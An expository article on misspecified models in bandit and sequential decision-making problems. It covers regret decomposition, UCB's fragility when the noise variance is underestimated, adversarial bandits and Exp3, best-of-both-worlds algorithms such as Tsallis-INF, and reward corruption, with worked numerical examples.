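# Model misspecification in sequential decision-making: assumptions that are too specific and assumptions that are too general

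## What a model is for a learner that acts, and the two ways it can fail

Sequential decision-making is the study of programs that choose an action, see the result and choose again. Such a program, called a learner, needs assumptions about how its environment produces rewards, because without them past results imply nothing about actions it has not yet tried. Those assumptions may exclude the environment the learner faces. Statisticians call this misspecification, and it causes problems for a learner that acts which do not arise when a program fits a curve to finished data.

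### The bandit problem

The simplest setting is the bandit problem. William R. Thompson introduced it in 1933 in an article about medical trials, because he was concerned that doctors kept to a fixed allocation of treatments while evidence about the drug came in. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush moved from running mice through a T-shaped maze to testing people on a machine with two levers. The machine was similar to a slot machine, which was nicknamed the one-armed bandit.

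The textbook *Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives an everyday example. A commuter can walk to work in 30 minutes or wait for a bus that takes only five, but the bus has no reliable timetable and sometimes never comes. Each morning the commuter decides how long to wait before walking. A commuter who leaves early may miss a quick ride and won't learn when the bus would have arrived, but long waits waste mornings. Exploration means trying an option to learn about it, and exploitation means using the option that looks best so far.

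Their two-lever example shows how little a few trials reveal about which option is better. A player has pulled each lever five times. The left lever paid 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10 dollars, and the right lever paid 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The averages are 4 dollars and 2 dollars, but they would be equal if one more of the five right pulls had paid 10 dollars. With 20 pulls left, the player has to decide how many to use on the lever that looks worse.

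Regret measures how well a learner strikes this balance. Over T rounds, it is the total expected reward of the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) in a stated comparison set, minus the learner's total expected reward. If the levers truly paid 4 and 2 dollars on average, a player who spent all 20 remaining pulls on the worse one would have a regret of 40 dollars. Researchers care most about how regret grows with T. If it grows like √T, it is about 32 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per round falls from 0.032 to 0.001. If regret is linear, it grows in proportion to T, and the average loss per round does not approach zero.

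In many applications, the learner also sees information, called the context, before it acts in each round. A shop choosing which advert to show may know that the visitor has just bought climbing shoes, which makes a click on a climbing harness more likely. In a contextual bandit, the learner's choices do not affect which context comes next. When they do, the situation is called a state. For example, a robot's step determines where it stands when it takes the next one. Problems with states belong to reinforcement learning and require the learner to plan ahead, which it never has to do in a bandit problem.

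### Model classes and misspecification

Let r(x, a) be the true average reward of action a in context x. A model is any function f(x, a) that might equal r, and the model class is the set of functions the learner treats as possible. One common class contains all weighted sums of d known features of the visitor and the advert, so the learner has only d weights to find. The narrower the class, the more it rules out about the environment. Realizability is the assumption that r is in the class, and misspecification means that r is not in it.

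How far r lies outside the class depends on the measure. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) uses the maximum gap, over all contexts and actions, between r and the best-fitting member of the class. That gap, written ε here, is the misspecification level. A maximum is easy to reason with but can mislead. A kind of visitor who appears once in a million rounds can push ε to 0.5 even if the class fits everybody else perfectly. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (2020) points out that the maximum can be arbitrarily large even in fairly benign cases. Krishnamurthy and Athey (2021), in *Optimal Model Selection in Contextual Bandits with Many Classes via Offline Oracles*, average the squared gap over the contexts instead. Their average also depends on how the learner picks its actions, so they take the worst case over all ways of picking them.

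The size of the class matters even when the class is right. An algorithm's worst-case regret over a class is its highest regret in any environment in that class, and minimax regret is the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee. Adding environments to a class can raise its minimax regret but never lower it, because each algorithm's worst case is then taken over more environments.

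### Too specific or too general

Lattimore and Szepesvári set out the resulting dilemma at the start of their book's part on adversarial bandits, in which an opponent may choose the rewards. They begin with the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful, and say that a useful bandit model should predict how algorithms will perform on future problems. A regret theorem, for example, predicts that if the environment belongs to the class, the algorithm's regret after T rounds will stay below a stated number.

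A model can be too specific, with assumptions so far from the facts that the learner may perform catastrophically worse than predicted. Suppose a learner assumes that click rates never change and always shows the advert with the highest average so far. One advert has had 10,000 showings and a click rate of 5%, and its rival has a steady rate of 3%. The first advert then goes out of date, and its true rate drops to 1%. Its running average takes another 10,000 showings to fall to 3%, during which the learner gets about 200 fewer clicks than it would have by showing the rival. A theorem that assumes fixed rates would not predict this loss.

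Some false assumptions do less damage. Lattimore and Szepesvári consider it critical to the standard bandit model that each action's mean reward stays roughly constant. The further assumption that each action's rewards all come from one unchanging distribution matters relatively little. A designer therefore has to ask which assumptions an algorithm actually depends on.

A model can also be too general, which makes the algorithm based on it overly cautious. In the click example, one algorithm in the book allows every advert as much random variation as a fair coin toss. Another uses the fact that a click is a yes-or-no event, so its variance at click rate μ is μ(1 − μ), which is very small when clicks are rare. For two adverts with rates close to 5%, the book's long-run formulas give the second algorithm about a fifth of the regret of the first. The first algorithm's guarantee is true but weaker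 than it had to be, because the algorithm keeps testing the worse advert long after the evidence is good enough.

When the model class is too narrow, the guarantee no longer applies, whereas when it is too broad, the guarantee remains valid but the learner earns less reward. Lattimore and Szepesvári call algorithms that work optimally across a range of models a "holy grail". Such an adaptive algorithm would come close to the best guarantee for each of several classes without knowing in advance which one holds.

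### The two parts of regret

Statisticians know the same tension as the bias-variance trade-off, and for regret it takes the form of a sum. Let the best policy in the class be the best one that the learner could follow if it chose by some member of its class. Then

regret = (reward of the best policy − reward of the best policy in the class) + (reward of the best policy in the class − reward of the learner).

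The first bracket is approximation error, the bias side, which remains however much data the learner has. The second is estimation error, the variance side, which comes from picking the wrong member of the class on limited data. In *Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2018), for example, the learner sorts contexts into bins and applies one rule per bin. Approximation error is what even the best such rules lose by ignoring differences within a bin, and estimation error is how far the learner falls short of those rules.

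The two parts grow at different speeds. For a class with d weights that contains the truth, the best achievable regret is of order √(dT), as Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2019), in *Model selection for contextual bandits*, record, leaving aside logarithms and the number of actions. Approximation error costs the same in every round. Its size follows from ε in one line. Suppose the learner has already found a member f of the class that is within ε of r everywhere, and takes the action that f ranks first:

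r(best) ≤ f(best) + ε ≤ f(chosen) + ε ≤ r(chosen) + 2ε.

The learner loses at most 2ε per round, or 0.02 when ε is 0.01. This loss comes from the class alone, and a learner that still has to find f from its own data may lose more.

We can compare a narrow class with 2 weights, which is wrong and adds 0.02 to the regret per round, with a correct class that has 50 weights. If we drop constants and logarithms and assume the narrow class has the same estimation error it would have if it were correct, the regret over T rounds is √(2T) + 0.02T for the narrow class and √(50T) for the correct one.

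| Rounds T | Narrow class: estimation + approximation | Narrow class: total | Broad class: total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 + 20 | 65 | 224 |
| 20,000 | 200 + 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 80,000 | 400 + 1,600 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 447 + 2,000 | 2,447 | 2,236 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 + 20,000 | 21,414 | 7,071 |

At 1,000 rounds the wrong model has less than a third of the regret of the broad class. Its lead is greatest at 20,000 rounds and gone at 80,000, and by a million rounds it has three times the regret of the broad class. The crossing point is very sensitive to the bias. If the bias adds 0.01 regret per round, the crossing point moves out to 320,000 rounds. So whether a simplification is worth making depends on how long the learner will run, which the designer often doesn't know. Krishnamurthy and Athey likewise conclude from the theory that no single class is best at every horizon,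 and that even a designer who knows the correct class can get better guarantees for the early rounds by starting with simpler ones.

Regret bounds for misspecified classes generally have this form, a familiar bound plus a term proportional to T, but the size of the extra term depends on the learner's objective. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies learners whose objective penalizes straying from a reference policy. For them, the extra term is of order ε²T, so an ε of 0.01 adds about 0.0001 per round, ignoring constants. That is far smaller than 0.02, but the total still grows linearly with T, and the result assumes that the designer knows ε in advance.

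These terms are upper limits, and a wrong model sometimes causes no regret. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) gives an example with two actions and no noise. The true rewards are 20 and 18, but the model class contains only pairs in which the first reward is three times the second. The closest pair is 28.5 and 9.5, which misses each true reward by 8.5, more than four times the difference between the two true rewards. Yet every pair in the class with positive rewards correctly ranks the first action above the second, so a learner that follows this ranking has no regret. The learner needs only the right order of actions from its model, and a model can give that order without accurate values.

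### Data that the learner chooses for itself

If the two rewards in that example are swapped, so that the first action yields 18 and the second 20, the class still ranks the first action higher. The learner takes it, receives 18, and settles on the model that predicts 18 for the first action and 6 for the second. From then on, it correctly predicts the reward it receives in every round, but it loses 2 per round forever. Its data cannot reveal the error because it never observes the reward of the second action.

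In ordinary supervised learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, the analyst would find this error quickly by setting some examples aside, fitting a narrow and a broad class to the rest, and comparing their errors on the held-out examples. Foster and colleagues describe this procedure, cross-validation, as the standard way to choose between a linear model, a decision tree and a neural network. They say bandit learning is harder because the learner must act before the data are complete and because its own actions determine which data it gets. For example, a film service that never recommends a particular film will have almost no data on who would have liked it.

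Under the definition that Krishnamurthy and Athey use, whether a class looks correct depends on how the learner acts. With the exchanged rewards, if the learner always takes the first action, the best-fitting pair has an average squared error of zero, and the class looks correct. If the learner takes each action half the time, the best-fitting pair has an average squared error of 88.2, although the environment and the class are the same. Krishnamurthy and Athey's strongest guarantee therefore holds only if the horizon is long enough or no policy can make a misspecified class seem well-specified.

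A learner that works from a log of an earlier policy's decisions has the same difficulty. The log contains rewards only for the actions that policy took, so *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) adds a third term, bandit error, to the sum of approximation and estimation error.

A learner that is still acting can create its own test set by choosing actions at random in some rounds, but this can reduce its reward. Suppose it does so in 50 rounds out of 1,000. If the true rewards are 18 and 20, those rounds reveal that the model is false. If the model is right and the true rewards are 18 and 6, the learner takes the worse action in half of the 50 rounds and loses 12 each time, or 300 in total. It cannot know beforehand which case it is in. A broader model class also needs more exploration than a narrow one, so the right number of random rounds depends on which class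 is needed, which is what those rounds are meant to determine. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, proved that choosing a model class while keeping regret low is strictly harder than choosing one in supervised learning.

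## A learner that assumes too little noise

In the simplest bandit problems, the questionable assumption is the variance of the rewards. Suppose two actions have fixed mean rewards of 1 and 0.5, and each reward is normally distributed around its mean. The learner doesn't know the means but assumes a value for the variance. If the true variance is larger, the environment lies outside the model class, even though everything else in the model is right.

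### The upper confidence bound algorithm

The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, uses the assumed variance to decide how far to trust an average. It plays each action once. In every later round t, it gives each action the score

average reward so far + √(2σ² log t / n),

where σ² is the assumed variance, n is the number of times it has played that action, and log is the natural logarithm. It plays the action with the highest score, sees the reward and recalculates. The second term is the bonus, which shrinks as the learner plays the action and slowly grows while the learner neglects it.

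For example, let σ² be 1. Suppose that in 100 rounds the learner has played one action 90 times, with an average of 1, and a second action 10 times, with an average of 0.5. The bonuses are 0.32 and 0.96, so the scores are 1.32 and 1.46. The learner therefore plays the second action next, although its average is half as high.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, shows that the proofs for many such algorithms use only one fact about chance: with high probability, every average stays within its bonus of the true mean. Let Δ be the gap between the two means. Once the worse action's bonus is well below Δ, its score can be the highest only if one of the averages has strayed too far. The bonus equals Δ after 2σ² log T / Δ² plays, which is also how often a UCB learner plays the worse action in the long run. Each of these plays costs Δ, so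 the regret is about

2σ² log T / Δ.

In the example this is 4 log T, or 37 after 10,000 rounds and 55 after a million. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no algorithm can achieve a smaller factor in front of log T in the long run if its regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every problem in the class.

If the true variance is larger than σ², the errors in the averages exceed their bonuses more often than the proof allows, so the guarantee no longer applies.

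### Rare runs with very large regret

The formula gives an average over many runs. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied how regret varies between runs and found a weakness that exists even when the assumed variance is right. For normal rewards, every algorithm that attains the Lai-Robbins rate has

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for large x up to a fixed fraction of T. The approximation is on a logarithmic scale, so it fixes the exponent of x at −1 but not the factors that grow more slowly than a power. The Cauchy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no mean, decays at the same rate. Here the tail is truncated, because regret can't exceed ΔT.

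This is compatible with logarithmic expected regret, since the sum of 1/x up to T is about log T. But the average squared regret grows at least roughly in proportion to T. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, give clinical trials as a setting where this matters, because a run with very large regret means many patients receive the worse treatment.

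These runs usually begin with a few unlucky draws from the best action. A learner plays an action it believes is inferior only about log T times, so a few low rewards can make it avoid the best action for a very long time. Overrating the worse action for most of a run would require a number of lucky draws proportional to T, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn proved that in runs with large regret, the worse action's average reward is still close to its true mean.

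A short calculation shows how the assumed variance affects this risk. Suppose the average of n draws from the best action has fallen to a distance d below the mean of the worse action. The learner will usually stay away until round T if the bonus is still smaller than d at that point, which requires n to be at least 2σ² log T / d². The average must also have fallen Δ + d below its own mean. If the true variance is σ₀², the probability of this is about

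exp(−n(Δ + d)² / 2σ₀²) = T^(−(σ²/σ₀²)(1 + Δ/d)²).

As d grows, the factor (1 + Δ/d)² approaches 1, so the likeliest way to lose the best action for a long time is a handful of extremely low draws. The probability is then of order T^(−σ²/σ₀²). Such a run costs about ΔT, so these runs contribute an amount of order

T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²)

to the expected regret. With the right variance the exponent is zero. If the learner assumes half the true variance, the contribution is of order √T.

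### How fast regret grows when the variance is wrong

Fan and Glynn proved that this exponent is correct for a UCB learner choosing between two actions with normal rewards. The learner assumes that the rewards have variance σ², and their true variance is σ₀². As T grows, the probability that the learner plays the worse action more than x times falls like x^(−σ²/σ₀²), again on a logarithmic scale. If σ₀² is larger than σ², the expected number of plays of the worse action is eventually at least T^(1−a) for every a above σ²/σ₀² and up to 1. Adding up the tail probabilities gives an upper limit with the same exponent. If the learner assumes half the true variance, the expected number therefore grows like √T, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of T.

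If the true variance is only 10% above the assumed variance, expected regret grows roughly like T^0.09, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log T. If the true variance is ten times the assumed variance, expected regret grows roughly like T^0.9, which is still sublinear but close to linear.

Fan and Glynn also simulated a learner that assumed a variance of 1 when the true variance was between 1 and 4. The probability that it spent at least 80% of its rounds on the worse action followed the predicted rate, T^(−1/σ₀²), where T is the number of rounds and σ₀² is the true variance. Ignoring constants, this rate gives a probability of one in ten over 10,000 rounds when the true variance is 4, compared with one in 10,000 when it is 1. The same theorem holds for Thompson sampling (from Thompson's 1933 article), which plays each action with the probability that it is best given the data so far.

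A learner that has the variance right can also underestimate noise if it treats correlated rewards as independent. Suppose each reward's deviation from the mean includes a fraction β of the previous reward's deviation. Averages of such rewards are less reliable than averages of independent ones, and the tail exponent is at least −(1 − β)/(1 + β). When β is one third, this bound is −1/2, the same as for a learner that assumes half the true variance.

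Yes-or-no rewards are safer when independent. For success rates of 80% and 70%, Fan and Glynn calculate a tail exponent of −1.34. But if the best action succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success and 50% after a failure, its overall success rate is still 80%, while the exponent rises to −0.58 and expected regret grows roughly as T^0.42.

Such errors are hard to detect from results. Fan and Glynn proved that in almost every sufficiently long run, the learner plays the worse action approximately 2σ² log T / Δ² times, where σ² is the assumed variance, regardless of the true variance. In a typical long run, a learner that assumes half the true variance therefore has about half the regret of one that assumes the correct variance. A designer who compared the two over a few hundred simulated runs could easily pick the wrong one for a long deployment.

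### Assuming too much noise

Assuming too much variance is safe, but the wider bonus multiplies the learner's regret by the ratio of the assumed variance to the true one. The table compares three learners in the example with means of 1 and 0.5, a true variance of 1 and 10,000 rounds. The third column gives the probability that the first draw from the best action is so low that the action's score stays below the other action's mean for the whole run.

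| Assumed variance | Regret in a typical run (long-run formula) | Chance of a ruinous first draw | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 1 in 4,900 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 37 | 1 in 1.2 million | −1 |
| 4 | 147 | less than 1 in 10¹⁹ | −4 |

Unneeded protection adds about 110 to the regret of the learner that assumes 4. The learner that assumes 0.5 saves about 18 in a typical run. A ruinous first draw adds nearly 5,000 to its regret, but the chance of one is 1 in 4,900, so this adds only about 1 to its expected regret. Unlucky sequences of several draws add a little more. The narrow bonus is therefore probably better on average over 10,000 rounds. But the saving grows like log T, while the expected regret from ruinous runs grows roughly like √T, so the narrow bonus is worse on average over a long enough horizon.

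Fan and Glynn turn this into a rule for choosing a safety margin. The designer picks a number b and multiplies the assumed variance by 1 + b. For normal rewards, this multiplies the bonus by √(1 + b), and the algorithm plays the worse action 1 + b times as often. If the original variance was right, the tail exponent moves from −1 to −(1 + b). They also proved that any algorithm with a tail exponent of −(1 + b) or lower throughout the class must play each worse action at least 1 + b times as often as the Lai-Robbins minimum.

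The margin also protects against a wrong model. Regret stays logarithmic for all independent rewards that are sub-Gaussian with a variance bound of (1 + b)σ². Roughly, this means that large deviations are no more likely than under a normal distribution with that variance. A designer who believes the variance is 1 but can't rule out 2 would set b to 1, and the regret after 10,000 rounds would double from 37 to 74. In simulations, a large enough b also seems to work for rewards that carry over from one play to the next as described above, but Fan and Glynn have no proof of this.

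The learner could instead estimate the variance from its own data. UCB-V, which Krishnamurthy covers, uses the observed variance in the bonus and adds a correction of 3 log T / n. Its guarantee requires rewards between 0 and 1, so the designer has to know the range of the rewards but no longer has to guess their variance. Other methods compare several bonus widths during the run, an approach called regret balancing.

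### When the designer knows no limit on the noise

Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit algorithms: Letting go of logarithmic regret for statistical robustness*, studied learners that have no bound on the variance or range of the rewards. They call an algorithm consistent if its regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T in every environment of the class. They proved that if the class contains all bounded reward distributions, or all sub-Gaussian ones, the regret of every consistent algorithm grows faster than log T in every environment, including those with very little noise.

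This is because two distributions can be almost impossible to tell apart even when one has a much higher mean. Suppose the worse action in the example also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 1,000. Its mean would rise to about 1.5, making it the best action. Yet a learner that played it 74 times, the number UCB needs for 10,000 rounds, would miss the large payment in 93% of runs. A known variance or range limits how much such rare payments can add to the mean. Without such a limit, the learner can never safely stop at a fixed multiple of log T plays.

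The extra regret can be small in the long run. Ashutosh and colleagues replace 2σ² in the bonus with a function f(t) that grows without limit but more slowly than any power of t. For sub-Gaussian rewards, regret after a start-up period is at most about 4f(T) log T / Δ. With f(t) = log t, the learner behaves like a UCB learner whose assumed variance is ½ log t, which is 4.6 after 10,000 rounds and 6.9 after a million. For rewards with heavier tails, where averages are unreliable, a variant leaves rewards larger than f(t) in absolute value out of the averages.

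The start-up period can be impractically long. If the true variance is 100, ½ log t reaches it only after e²⁰⁰ rounds, and until then the learner assumes too little noise. A rough guess of the standard deviation solves most of this problem. In one experiment, the better action had a standard deviation of 10, and Ashutosh and colleagues gave the learner a guess of 8. They set f(t) to 8 × 8² + log t, so the assumed variance was at least 256. Averaged over 200 runs, this learner had lower regret than one that used log t alone. Because f still grows without limit, the long-run guarantee holds even if the guess is far too low.

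A designer who knows a limit on the rewards can achieve logarithmic regret without knowing the shape of their distribution. Panda and Agrawal study a generalized UCB algorithm that uses such limits, for example a known interval containing all rewards or, for heavy-tailed rewards, a known bound on a moment such as the average squared reward. They prove that it attains the best possible logarithmic rate and that the probability of regret above x falls at least about as fast as 1/x, which researchers had previously shown only for much narrower families of distributions. These results require the assumed limit to be correct. If the rewards can take only a known, finite set of values, Panda and Agrawal's upper bound on the tail exactly matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound. For rewards anywhere in an interval, the two bounds still differ, so the true tail may be lighter than 1/x.

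## Rewards that are fixed on average, and rewards an opponent may choose

Even if a UCB learner assumes the wrong variance, its assumption that each action has a fixed mean reward may be correct. The fixed-mean assumption defines the stochastic bandit model. The adversarial bandit model drops it and requires only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The rewards may follow any sequence, even one that an opponent picks after reading the learner's code.

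Regret needs a new definition here, because actions no longer have means. Researchers usually compare the learner with the best single action in hindsight:

regret = (total reward of the action that pays most over all T rounds) − (learner's expected total reward).

A stricter standard would compare the learner with the best action in each round, but Lattimore and Szepesvári show that an opponent could then inflict a regret of T(1 − 1/K) over T rounds on any learner with K actions. They also warn against the common belief that adversarial algorithms suit changing environments. If one advert is best in the first half of a run and another is best in the second half, low regret only means doing about as well as showing one of the two throughout.

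### Why a predictable learner fails

A deterministic learner always makes the same choice after the same history, so an opponent who knows the algorithm can predict each choice and give that action a reward of 0 and every other action a reward of 1. After T rounds, the learner's total reward is 0. The rewards of all K actions sum to T(K − 1), so at least one action has a total reward of T(1 − 1/K) or more. Every deterministic algorithm can therefore have a regret of at least T(1 − 1/K), which is half of T when there are two actions.

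UCB is deterministic, and a simple sequence of rewards can leave it with a total of 0. Suppose the first action gives a reward of 0 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds, and the second action does the reverse. The learner tries the first action in round 1 and the second in round 2, and gets 0 both times. Both averages are 0, so only the bonuses matter, and the learner plays whichever action it has played less often. If it breaks ties in favour of the first action, it alternates between the two and gets 0 every time. Over 100,000 rounds, playing either action every time would have earned 50,000, and tossing a fair coin to choose in each round would have earned about the same.

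UCB can do badly even if nobody is trying to exploit it. In *Tsallis-INF*, Zimmert and Seldin (2018) simulated an environment in which the best action's mean reward always exceeded the others by the same gap Δ, but the general level of rewards shifted. In some phases the best action had a mean of Δ and the others 0, and in the other phases the means were 1 and 1 − Δ. Each phase was 1.6 times as long as the one before. Over 10 million rounds, the regret of both UCB and Thompson sampling grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. Thompson sampling chooses actions randomly, so randomizing is not enough by itself. Both algorithms compare averages from different periods, so an action can look good only because the learner played it while rewards were high.

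Such shifts occur naturally when feedback consists of comparisons. Suppose two learners each pick an item, a user says which is better, and each learner counts a win as its reward. When one learner picks a stronger item, all of the other learner's items win less often. In the standard model of this problem, the expected rewards of a learner's items rise and fall together, and the gaps between them stay the same.

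### Exp3

Peter Auer and colleagues introduced the best-known algorithm for the adversarial model, Exp3, in 1995. The name stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". The version described here works with losses, where an action's loss is 1 minus its reward. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner gives every action the weight exp(−ηL), where L is the action's total estimated loss so far and η is a constant called the learning rate.
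2. It divides the weights by their sum to turn them into probabilities, and draws an action at random.
3. It sees the reward, divides the loss of the chosen action by the probability with which it chose that action, and adds the result to L. The other actions get an estimated loss of 0 for the round.

The division in the third step, known as importance weighting, makes up for the rounds in which the learner did not see an action's loss. Suppose an action has a loss of 0.6 and the learner picks it with probability 0.2. The estimate is then 3 in a fifth of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages to the true loss of 0.6. The learner gets an unbiased estimate for every action although it sees the loss of only one. But the estimates are noisy, with a variance of y²(1 − p)/p for an action with loss y and probability p. For a loss of 1 and a probability of 0.01, the variance is 99.

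A high learning rate makes the learner concentrate quickly on the action that looks best, even if it looks best only because of noise. A low rate makes it explore for too long. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that for any sequence of rewards, Exp3's regret is at most

log K / η + ηTK / 2.

The rate η = √(2 log K / (TK)) makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes √(2TK log K).

No algorithm can guarantee much lower regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that worst-case regret is at least of order √(TK) even if the means are fixed, because the means can be so close together that the learner needs most of the run to tell them apart. Dropping the assumption of fixed means therefore hardly raises minimax regret. The broader model leads to higher regret on easier problems, where UCB's regret grows only like log T.

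### The cost of protection when the means are fixed

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions for 100,000 rounds, and their yes-or-no rewards have means of 0.50 and 0.55. Such rewards have a variance of at most 1/4, so the leading term of UCB's regret is log T / (2Δ), or about 115. Exp3's guaranteed upper bound on regret is about 527. If an opponent chooses the rewards, a deterministic learner's regret can reach 50,000.

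If we take these numbers at face value, UCB loses about 412 less than Exp3 when its assumption is right and up to 49,473 more when it is wrong. Exp3 would then be the better choice whenever the chance of a worst-case opponent exceeds about 0.8%. UCB's advantage also depends on the gap between the means. If the gap were only 0.01, UCB's leading term would be 576, more than Exp3's guarantee.

Exp3's guarantee covers the worst-case reward sequence, so its actual regret can be much lower. Lattimore and Szepesvári simulated Exp3 on this problem with various learning rates. The expected regret varied with the rate, between roughly 100 and 250, so a good rate brings it to less than half the bound of 527. Ignoring noise in the estimates gives a rough explanation. The probability of the worse action in round t would then be 1/(1 + exp(ηΔt)), and the regret would add up to log 2 / η, which is 263 at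 the rate that minimizes the bound, 0.0026. A higher rate lowers the regret until noise in the estimates becomes the bigger problem. It also weakens the guarantee for arbitrary rewards, raising the bound from 527 to about 2,035 at a rate of 0.02.

The guarantee also concerns expected regret, and regret in a single run can be far higher. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe an environment with two actions in which, for long enough runs, Exp3's regret is at least T/4 with a probability above 1/131. In the first half of the run, the first action has no loss and the second has a constant loss between 1/4 and 1/2. In the second half, the first action has a loss of 1 and the second has none. If the learner plays the second action during the first half, when its probability has become tiny, it divides the loss by that probability and gets an estimate so large that it avoids the action for the rest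 of the run. In other runs, the learner switches in time and has a lower total loss than it would have had by playing either action throughout. Its regret in those runs is negative, which keeps the average low.

A variant called Exp3-IX adds a small constant to the probability before dividing, which limits how large an estimate can get. Its regret is of order √(TK), up to logarithmic factors, except with a small probability that can be chosen.

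### One algorithm for both models

A designer who doesn't know which model holds wants an algorithm whose regret grows like log T if the means are fixed and like √T if they are not. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, gave the first algorithm that achieves both, up to logarithmic factors. It starts by assuming fixed means and keeps testing that assumption.

In their version for two actions, the learner picks each action with probability ½ until the estimated averages differ clearly, which takes τ rounds. From then on it mostly plays the action that looks better, and in round t it plays the other one with probability τ/(2t). Over T rounds, it plays that other action about (τ/2) log(T/τ) more times, few enough to keep regret low if the action really is worse.

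After every round, the learner checks that the estimated gap between the actions is within a range set by the exploration phase, and that each action's importance-weighted average is close to the plain average of the rewards the learner received from it. These two averages should be close because both estimate the same number if the means are fixed. If either check fails, the learner switches permanently to a version of Exp3.

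These tests must be strict enough that an opponent who passes them can't add much regret, yet lenient enough that rewards with fixed means almost never fail them, even though the learner rarely samples the action that looks worse. Bubeck and Slivkins proved that tests can meet both requirements. With K actions, their general algorithm has regret of at most order (K/Δ) log²T log K when the means are fixed and √(TK) (log T)^(3/2) log K when the rewards are arbitrary, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action's mean reward and another action's.

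They call the result a theoretical proof of concept, and its constants are large. The two-action version stops exploring when the estimated averages differ by 288 log T / √t. If the true gap is 0.05, this happens only in runs of about 19 billion rounds or more. In a shorter run, the learner picks both actions equally often and loses 0.025 per round. Auer and Chiang refined the approach in 2016 and reached the optimal rate for fixed means, but their bound for arbitrary rewards still has an extra logarithmic factor, and their learner needs T in advance.

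Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, Tsallis-INF, needs no test and doesn't need to know T. It estimates losses in the same way as Exp3 but replaces the exponential weights. In round t, an action with total estimated loss L has the probability

t / (L − x)²,

where the learner picks x so that the probabilities add up to 1. (The formula comes from a function called the Tsallis entropy.)

Suppose the means are fixed and one action is worse than the best by Δ. After t rounds its total loss is higher by about Δt, so the learner plays it with probability roughly t/(Δt)² = 1/(Δ²t). Summing over T rounds gives about log T / Δ² plays of the worse action and a regret of about log T / Δ, the same order as UCB's. In the example with a gap of 0.05, the learner would play the worse action with probability about 4% at round 10,000 and 0.4% at round 100,000.

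The proof covers both models with one inequality. For two actions, let w be the probability of the worse action in round t. Leaving out smaller terms, regret is at most the sum over all rounds of c√w/√t, where c is a constant. Since w can't exceed 1, this sum is at most 2c√T for any rewards. If the means are fixed, regret also equals the sum of Δw. Zimmert and Seldin write regret as twice itself minus itself, and apply the inequality to the first part and the equation to the second:

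regret ≤ sum of (2c√w/√t − Δw).

Each term is at most c²/(Δt) for any w, so the total is at most of order log T / Δ. Playing the worse action often would make the first part large, but the amount subtracted even larger.

The table applies the published bounds to the two-action example. UCB's entries for fixed means include only the leading terms of its bounds, so they are not full guarantees. Tsallis-INF's entries are for the version that uses the simpler estimates described above.

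| Algorithm | Means 0.50 and 0.55, 100,000 rounds | Same means, 10 million rounds | Any rewards, 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 115 | 161 | can reach 50,000 |
| Exp3, rate set for T | at most 527 | at most 5,266 | at most 527 |
| Tsallis-INF | at most 1,237 | at most 1,623 | at most 1,790 |

At 100,000 rounds, Exp3 has a better guarantee than Tsallis-INF in both models, because the constants for Tsallis-INF are larger. At 10 million rounds, Tsallis-INF's guarantee for fixed means is less than a third of Exp3's. Tsallis-INF's measured regret is much lower than these bounds. In Zimmert and Seldin's simulations with fixed means, a version of Tsallis-INF with less noisy estimates clearly beat UCB and Exp3 and came close to Thompson sampling, which had the lowest regret. Its regret stayed logarithmic in the environment with shifting levels.

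The logarithmic bound requires a single best action, because the proof can leave only one action out of the sum. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) states the same condition in its version of the theorem. Zimmert and Seldin suspect that the condition is unnecessary. In their simulations with one inferior action, regret did not rise as they increased the number of equally good actions.

A more fundamental limit is that Tsallis-INF's guarantee compares the learner with the action that is best on average over all possible runs, not with the action that turned out best in each run. The two are the same if the opponent fixes all rewards in advance, but they can differ if the opponent reacts to the learner. Zimmert and Seldin cite Auer and Chiang's proof that no algorithm with optimal regret for fixed means can also have optimal expected regret against an opponent who reacts, or the best possible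 high-probability bound for arbitrary rewards. A designer who wants to guard against rare disastrous runs therefore has to give up some performance when the means are fixed.

### Stochastic rewards with a corruption budget

Many environments lie between the two models. For example, an advertiser's click rates may be stable except for some fraudulent clicks. Lykouris and colleagues modeled such environments in 2018. In their model, each action's rewards are drawn from a distribution with a fixed mean, and an opponent then changes some of them. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any action's reward, and the total over all rounds is at most C, which the learner does not know.

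An opponent can ruin a UCB learner by changing only a few rewards. In the example with means of 0.50 and 0.55, if the opponent changes every reward from the better action to 0, that action's observed average stays at 0. The learner then plays it only while its bonus, √(log t / 2n) after n plays, exceeds the other action's score of at least about 0.5. This happens about 23 times in 100,000 rounds, so the opponent changes at most about 23 rewards. The learner chooses the worse action in almost all the other rounds and loses nearly 5,000 in expected reward. An unlucky series of early draws can cause the same failure, but here the opponent causes it deliberately.

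Gupta and colleagues proved in 2019 that an algorithm can keep regret to the order of the usual logarithmic term plus KC. Zimmert and Seldin improved this for Tsallis-INF. With two actions, their bound is of order

log T / Δ + √(C log T / Δ).

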